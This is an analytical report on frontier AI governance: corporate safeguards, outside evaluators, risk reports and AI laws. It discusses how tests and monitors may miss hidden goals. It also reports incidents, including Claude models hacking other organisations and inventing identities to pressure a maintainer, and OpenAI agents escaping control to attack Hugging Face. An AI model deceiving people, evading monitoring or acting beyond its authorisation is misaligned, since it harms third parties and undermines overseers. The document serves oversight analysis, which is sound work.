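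The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points) and still released a model much better at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone can download the weights, so Moonshot can't add protections to existing copies, and users could train them on the missing material. Kimi K3.1 Pro still became the leading open-weight model, so the commercial cost was probably small. Even so, the decision shows that at least one Chinese developer would accept worse performance for the sake of safety.

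Amodei argues that costly choices like these far outweigh Calvin's complaints. He also lists supporting California's safety law, delaying Claude Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He acknowledges that some of these may have had other motives, but they do show that Anthropic will give up revenue for its stated mission. However, a company can choose when to make a voluntary sacrifice and how large to make it, while a promise to pause could bind it at a time it didn't choose. Anthropic has a good record on voluntary sacrifices, but it withdrew its promise to pause before anyone could see whether it would keep that promise.

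### What binds the directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company are expected to put its shareholders first, but directors of a public benefit corporation can also weigh a public mission and other people's interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). If Anthropic's directors delay a profitable model for safety, this legal form protects them from lawsuits by investors.

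The status does much less to make directors choose safety. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over whether directors have struck the right balance, and at a large listed company they need about $2 million worth of shares. Someone harmed by a model could not sue on these grounds. A company can also give up the status. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC later discovered from state records.

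Anthropic and OpenAI have separate bodies that are supposed to protect their missions. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have no comparable body with power over their directors, and their founders control most of the votes. Outsiders who want to change either company's safety decisions have to persuade a few people or rely on the law.

#### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI's structure failed its one severe test, in November 2023, when employees and Microsoft, a rich partner, turned out to have more power than the nonprofit board that controlled the company. The board fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety, which it had the legal power to do. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back within days. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left, according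 to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety. These are stronger formal powers than most companies give anyone outside management. State attorneys general agreed to the arrangement and require the foundation to focus on safety and security.

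The law professor Jesse Fried doubts that they have solved the problem. He told Gioino that Altman chose the present board, and almost every foundation director also sits on the company's board. Directors who have to approve a company decision might find it awkward to then veto it to protect the mission. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if it made a stock market listing difficult. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't test the committee's independence, because management appears to have supported it. A case in which the committee opposed a release that Altman wanted would be a better test.

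Courts haven't provided much of a check either. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it for abandoning its original mission, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026. Former board members testified that Altman had misled them. If the board struggled to get accurate information in 2023, a committee that depends on executives for test results could struggle too.

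#### Anthropic and its trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed to keep its trustees from having a financial interest in Anthropic, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees choose their own successors, and the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Since the listing, the company's seven founders have together held 50.1% of the shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors.

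On paper, the trust can outvote the founders' directors by four to three. But 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports an exception for one of the trust's four seats. If the trust chooses a new director for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In a serious dispute, the trust could therefore be sure of only three seats, and employees would decide who held the fourth.

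That arrangement might work well if employees are more worried about safety than management is. It would have worked badly at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff sided with the chief executive. Many employees also own stock and would lose money if a long pause reduced its price.

Investors may be able to abolish the trust. Before the listing, Gioino reported that a large enough majority could do this and also remove the directors the trust had appointed. Fried thinks this power makes the structure workable, because guardians who know they can be removed won't go too far. He and his coauthor Idan Reiter identify only three for-profit companies that have let such guardians override investors. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board refused to renew an Israeli licence. Its parent company, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value, then overrode the board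 and gave the licensee permanent rights.

This same power of investors to abolish the trust looks much worse from a safety perspective. The trust would matter most if its trustees wanted to stop something very profitable, which is also when investors would have the strongest reason to abolish it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter before the listing and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic has not published that agreement, so the public can't read the exact terms.

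The stock market listing puts conflicting pressures on Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public mission, and managers who own stock will notice if they do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic did not intend to slow down alone and considers recursive self-improvement essential to its business. The training delay a month later went further than the prospectus had led him to expect.

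But a listed company can also be sued and penalized if it misleads investors about important facts. This gives it a reason to be candid that a voluntary safety policy does not provide. On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Investors and the public could read this at the same time. The law protects investors from false statements, but it does not require a company to slow down after making a truthful disclosure.

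Anthropic's trust has never publicly overruled the founders, so nobody knows how it would behave under pressure. Its members in October were a global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look well suited to governing a company but not chosen for their knowledge of AI safety. They had also left vacant one of the four board seats they fill, so when Anthropic filed to go public, the trust's appointees held only three of the six occupied seats.

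## Whether outsiders can check what AI companies say

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee learn about a model mainly from the people who built it, and the public learns only what the company publishes. An outside checker could help both groups. It would need access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it, independence from the company, the right to publish its findings, and the power to stop something dangerous.

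Financial auditors have all five to a large degree. They see a company's books, pass professional exams and aren't allowed to own shares in a client. Their opinion appears in the annual report, and a listed company that can't get its accounts audited can be removed from the stock exchange.

No check on frontier AI is as strong as that. METR, the best-known outside evaluator, has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The table compares two of METR's arrangements at Anthropic, government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and employees who speak out.

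| | METR's October review | METR's embedded team | Government testers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal report | Internal tools, data and interviews | Unreleased models, if the company agrees | Whatever their jobs show them |
| Skill | High, but few people | High, but few people | High, especially in security | Often the highest |
| Independence | No cash from the company, but social ties to it | No cash from the company, but social ties to it | Public funding, but national interests | Salary and often stock |
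| Right to publish | Anthropic could veto | Anthropic can remove evidence | They publish their own reports | Contracts and the law restrict it |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None | None |

### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

A risk report is a developer's assessment of the catastrophic risks its models pose and the safeguards against them. Anthropic published its second on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

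Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates misalignment that the company knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It also separates pervasive misalignment from the context-dependent kind, which appears only in some situations. The argument consists of eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
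3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely.
4. Severe, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic has missed should do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
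8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

A secret loyalty would come under the last claim, to which Anthropic gives less than a page of the report.

Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against a model that is thoroughly misaligned and has hidden it. For that case, its argument depends mostly on such a model being unlikely to exist and not very good at acting covertly. Anthropic gives four reasons why such a model is unlikely to exist: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. It judges that each reason makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

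That reasoning is sound if the four reasons are independent, but they might not be. If models can hide their goals from Anthropic's tests, the tests on the new models are unreliable, and so is the belief that the earlier ones were safe. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, that they may be better at acting covertly, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which might catch mistakes in the reasoning but is hardly independent evidence about Claude.

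Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several serious failures that Anthropic disclosed in the report, including agents that had access to sensitive resources with no restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic had also let its grading of models during training influence their written reasoning. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns good grades, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting hidden goals. The Next Web considers the most serious failure to be that, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but it shows that an honest company can be wrong about its own safeguards for eleven months.

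### METR's verdict in October

METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion. The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

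In effect, the reviewers accepted something close to Anthropic's first claim and doubted that several of the others provided much assurance. This is worrying for later models, because limited capability is the one protection that AI progress removes. Even if Anthropic kept every safeguard it had in July, the risk would rise with the next model that was better at acting covertly.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not check it against the underlying data. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or vetoed it. It did neither, and METR made only small changes to the wording and methods after Anthropic commented. An unused veto can still make reviewers more cautious, but the phrase "far from adequate" shows little sign of caution.

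METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's first risk report in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review, so outside reviewers can improve a company's reasoning even when they can't make it change its plans.

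### What METR could see and say in November

METR had much better access for the two documents it published on November 5, its assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up and its review of the August report's section on automated research. It could compare the private version of the report with internal data and question staff. It could also tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted information.

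According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's redactions from the speed-up assessment included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reports that Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

This is a reasonable motive, since publishing methods that speed up AI research would make racing worse. But it leaves the public relying heavily on METR's judgment, as METR points out. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another team might have read it differently. A second evaluator, with no ties to the first, could see the same evidence and publish its own conclusion without giving rivals anything useful.

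*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

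Anthropic's public statement was probably not false, but it left out how close the figure was. That omission matters because METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The company's tests did little to settle the question. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the report, points out that models had reached the top of the scale on the company's best task-based tests.

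### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

There are financial ties too. METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. The main backers of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient also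 paid for. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

METR's main defence is that it has been open about things that an evaluator wanting only to please Anthropic would mostly have kept quiet. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, and it disclosed the redactions and the check that Anthropic dropped halfway through. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

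Social ties could still affect how METR interprets ambiguous evidence. A reviewer who likes and trusts the people at Anthropic may be quicker to accept an innocent explanation. Readers can normally check for this by examining the evidence themselves, but in November they couldn't see the most important parts.

Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions. It wants evaluators to be experts who understand how tests can mislead, and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR employees now have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own staff,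 and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The October review came out after this announcement, but Anthropic had a veto over it because the older terms applied.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has begun talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. More evaluators would make the system less dependent on METR's social circle. But Accenture partnered with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses, so it has its own commercial interest.

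Gyges's point about staffing is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR's whole assessment of the speed-up took about six person-months. The problem gets worse when the evidence is a record of what AI agents have done, as one of Anthropic's own searches shows.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious. If METR's six embedded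 staff read the flagged transcripts themselves at one a minute, they would need about 13 years:

9,200,000 minutes ÷ (6 people × 480 minutes a day × 240 days a year) ≈ 13.3 years

Evaluators therefore have to use AI for most of the reading, and ideally that AI would not come from the company they are checking. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing evidence for somebody else, which also shows that outside review can help before it begins.

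Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic would attract attention if it expelled METR after inviting it in so publicly, and it has pledged to use outside auditors under the White House Accord. But a company would attract much less attention if it just answered difficult questions more slowly. Amodei's proposed law would address this by making embedded evaluators compulsory. It would work better if a public body chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on the industry.

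### How well tests can find hidden goals

Even an independent evaluator can't report what nobody knows how to measure. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says people are too eager to discuss "verifying" and "auditing" safety before there are clear claims to verify. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

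Better access to a model does seem to help auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors more than chat access. It is weaker evidence that they would succeed today, because the teams knew something was wrong with the model, and the model was much less capable than current ones.

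AI companies have recently acknowledged limits in how well they can understand and monitor their own models. On December 3, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of how a model works had proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are progressing better, and Anthropic already uses them in some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI has admitted gaps in its monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found further vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

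How reassuring a clean test result should be depends on how often the test would catch a misaligned model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the test never raises a false alarm. These numbers are illustrative. If the test catches 80% of such models, the chance that a model which passes has a hidden goal is:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%

If the test catches only 30%, the chance is:

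(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2%

The first test removes most of the danger and the second removes little, but a reader of the risk report would see the same result from both. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of the detection rate for the strongest current models. Regular audits of models with planted goals would help produce one. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a related point about Anthropic's evaluators, saying that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

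### What government testers have found

AISI doesn't depend on AI companies for money, and it has published findings that embarrassed both a company and itself. In one exercise, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual filters against hacking, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI says it has found no evidence of real-world harm, and it no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

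AISI reported this incident on August 4, ten days before Anthropic published its risk report on Mythos 5. The incident shows that the model would deceive and pressure a stranger to complete a task, which helps in judging how it might behave with more freedom. It doesn't show that the model had a hidden long-term goal.

Government testers usually need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model, but anyone can download and test an open-weight model. In September 2025, the US testing body CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. That was valuable information about a company that discloses little. But a testing institute that is independent of companies may still not be independent of its own government. CAISI belongs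 to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so a foreign developer might reasonably want a second opinion.

### What employees have revealed

Employees can reveal things that a company would not show an evaluator, but they often risk their careers and savings to do it. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Kokotajlo, then a researcher there, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story was published. Kokotajlo later told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

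Neither disclosure depended on special whistleblower protection. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who thought a model was too dangerous to train might have had nothing illegal to report.

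California's frontier AI law has partly filled this gap since January 2026. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update those who use it on the company's response.

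The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovered a secret loyalty by chance might not qualify, and an embedded evaluator is not an employee. It also doesn't cover going to the press, as the employees who spoke to Axios in November did. From 2027, the attorney general has to publish anonymised summaries of the reports, which should give the first public indication of how many people have used the law.

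## Whether governments will bind the companies

Anthropic decides whether METR's staff may keep working inside the company. A law could take that kind of decision away from companies, and an EU law partly has. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model sold in the EU and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. American state laws are milder and mostly require a company to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents.

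*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, explains why a legislature might start with disclosure. The evidence that companies have to reveal now should help legislators write better rules later, which is a way around the kind of dilemma that Collingridge described. This approach makes sense if legislators will still have the chance to write those rules, and if somebody checks the evidence.

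### What the laws require

The table compares the three main laws. California's, usually called SB 53, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | Developers' duties start on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
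| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Close to California's | Document every model; test the riskiest ones, reduce their risks and secure them |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | European Commission |
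| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act has had some delays, but few of them help frontier developers. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act, came out in July 2025, more than two months late. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, but leaving the duties for general-purpose models in place. Meta refused to sign the code, though the act still applies to the company.

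California can fine a company for failing to publish the required documents, making false statements about risk or breaking its own framework, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) explains. The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a test it had promised and releasing a model early, and suppose the regulator would catch it half the time. The expected fines, at the maximum for one violation, are:

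California: 0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million

EU: 0.5 × 3% × $10 billion = $150 million

Only the European fine is large enough that a company should expect to lose money by skipping the test. California could penalize a company for several violations, and the Commission might ask for much less than the maximum, but the gap between the two fines is so wide that neither is likely to close it. So California's law has to work mainly through publicity.

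The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its recall. Neither American law includes a comparable power or defines how much risk is unacceptable. Under California's law, a company complies if it publishes its plan and follows it, even if the plan is poor.

### Which duties bear on the two dangers

Several duties directly address takeover by misaligned AI. SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to cover models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The EU's code lists loss of control as one of four main systemic risks for developers to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is much less certain to cover purely internal ones.

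The laws do far less about concentrated power. The most relevant duty is probably in SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. That could make it harder for an employee to plant a secret loyalty in a model, but not for a chief executive who can authorise the change. The AI Act bans some manipulative systems and social scoring, but it exempts military and national security uses, the uses that matter most for a coup. None of the three laws limits who may use a company's strongest models or how many autonomous weapons one person can command.

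Many other AI rules, such as the AI Act's copyright duties and Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, don't bear on extreme power concentration or AI takeover. Some proposed rules also address other problems. In January, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media agreed to back a single California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). Such rules may be worth having, but the number of AI laws is poor evidence that governments are containing the catastrophic risks.

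### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, they can choose how clear their obligations are.

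California wrote SB 53 with the danger of AI escaping its developer's control in mind, but the law apparently did not cover the best-known case. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

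California sued OpenAI anyway. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the suit on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

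*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations yet. If Bonta wins, a judge could end up supervising a frontier company's internal testing, which no AI law in the United States has achieved. But courts are slow, and several more generations of models may be released before the case ends.

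A few changes in company behaviour can be traced to a rule, but they are not very impressive. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to satisfy the law. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Nathan Calvin complains that the framework is weaker than the company's main safety policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment, while Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, because if a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company's lawyers will want the company to promise less in it.

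Another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, has had a clearer effect. Sokhansanj notes for the Institute for Law & AI that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted theirs. Their compliance shows that a law can get companies to disclose things they would otherwise have kept quiet, though these disclosures do little to lower the risk of extreme power concentration or AI takeover.

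### The White House Accord

The federal government's main response to the summer's incidents was an agreement with no legal force. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

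1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

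This sensible design is close to how a bank organises its own risk management, but banks also have government examiners. Under the accord, the company picks the auditor and the last layer is its own board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". It also notes that on the same day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

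The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor, and a public roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

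A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Signing would mean more if the companies also published the auditors' terms, including what the auditors can see and whether they can publish. The accord requires little new of Anthropic, which already has METR, or of OpenAI, which already has a safety committee. It could change more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The accord covers misaligned and misused models, but it doesn't address a chief executive who wants to use a well-behaved model to gain power.

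No public body has the job of enforcing the accord, but a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would be taking a legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), the FTC opened an investigation of several signatories shortly before the accord, and its chairman now sits on the task force.

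The task force has also made demands that go beyond the text. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip and interfered with government websites. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said a model in testing had submitted visa applications. The task force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" for companies (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). It's unclear what the task force could do to a company that refused, but few companies would want to risk refusing after what the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

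OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They are modeling it on FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers that Hassabis proposed copying. Austin objects that FINRA works because a federal agency supervises it, and the new body has no such supervisor.

### Congress and the states

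Congress has so far neither regulated frontier AI nor stopped the states from doing so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of a ban then tried and failed to attach one to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose that attempt, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but it can make them expensive to defend.

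A federal law that overrides state laws could raise or lower risk, depending on what replaces them. A uniform rule that included the power to block dangerous models would be much stronger than SB 53. A federal disclosure law that also stopped states from going further could leave the country with less protection than it has now, since states have taken most of the action so far.

Federal proposals range from mandatory testing to a ban on superintelligence. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to submit to testing by the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go furthest, outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor"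 traits, pausing advanced development and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) argues that the traits are broad enough to cover existing systems. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban seems to fit the danger better and might attract more votes.

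Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin adds that some of its language seemed designed to keep states from blocking dangerous deployments, and that it set a very high bar for the federal government to block them. These provisions are hard to reconcile with Amodei's published view that states should mostly be free to go further and that the government should be able to stop a release. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

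### Votes and money

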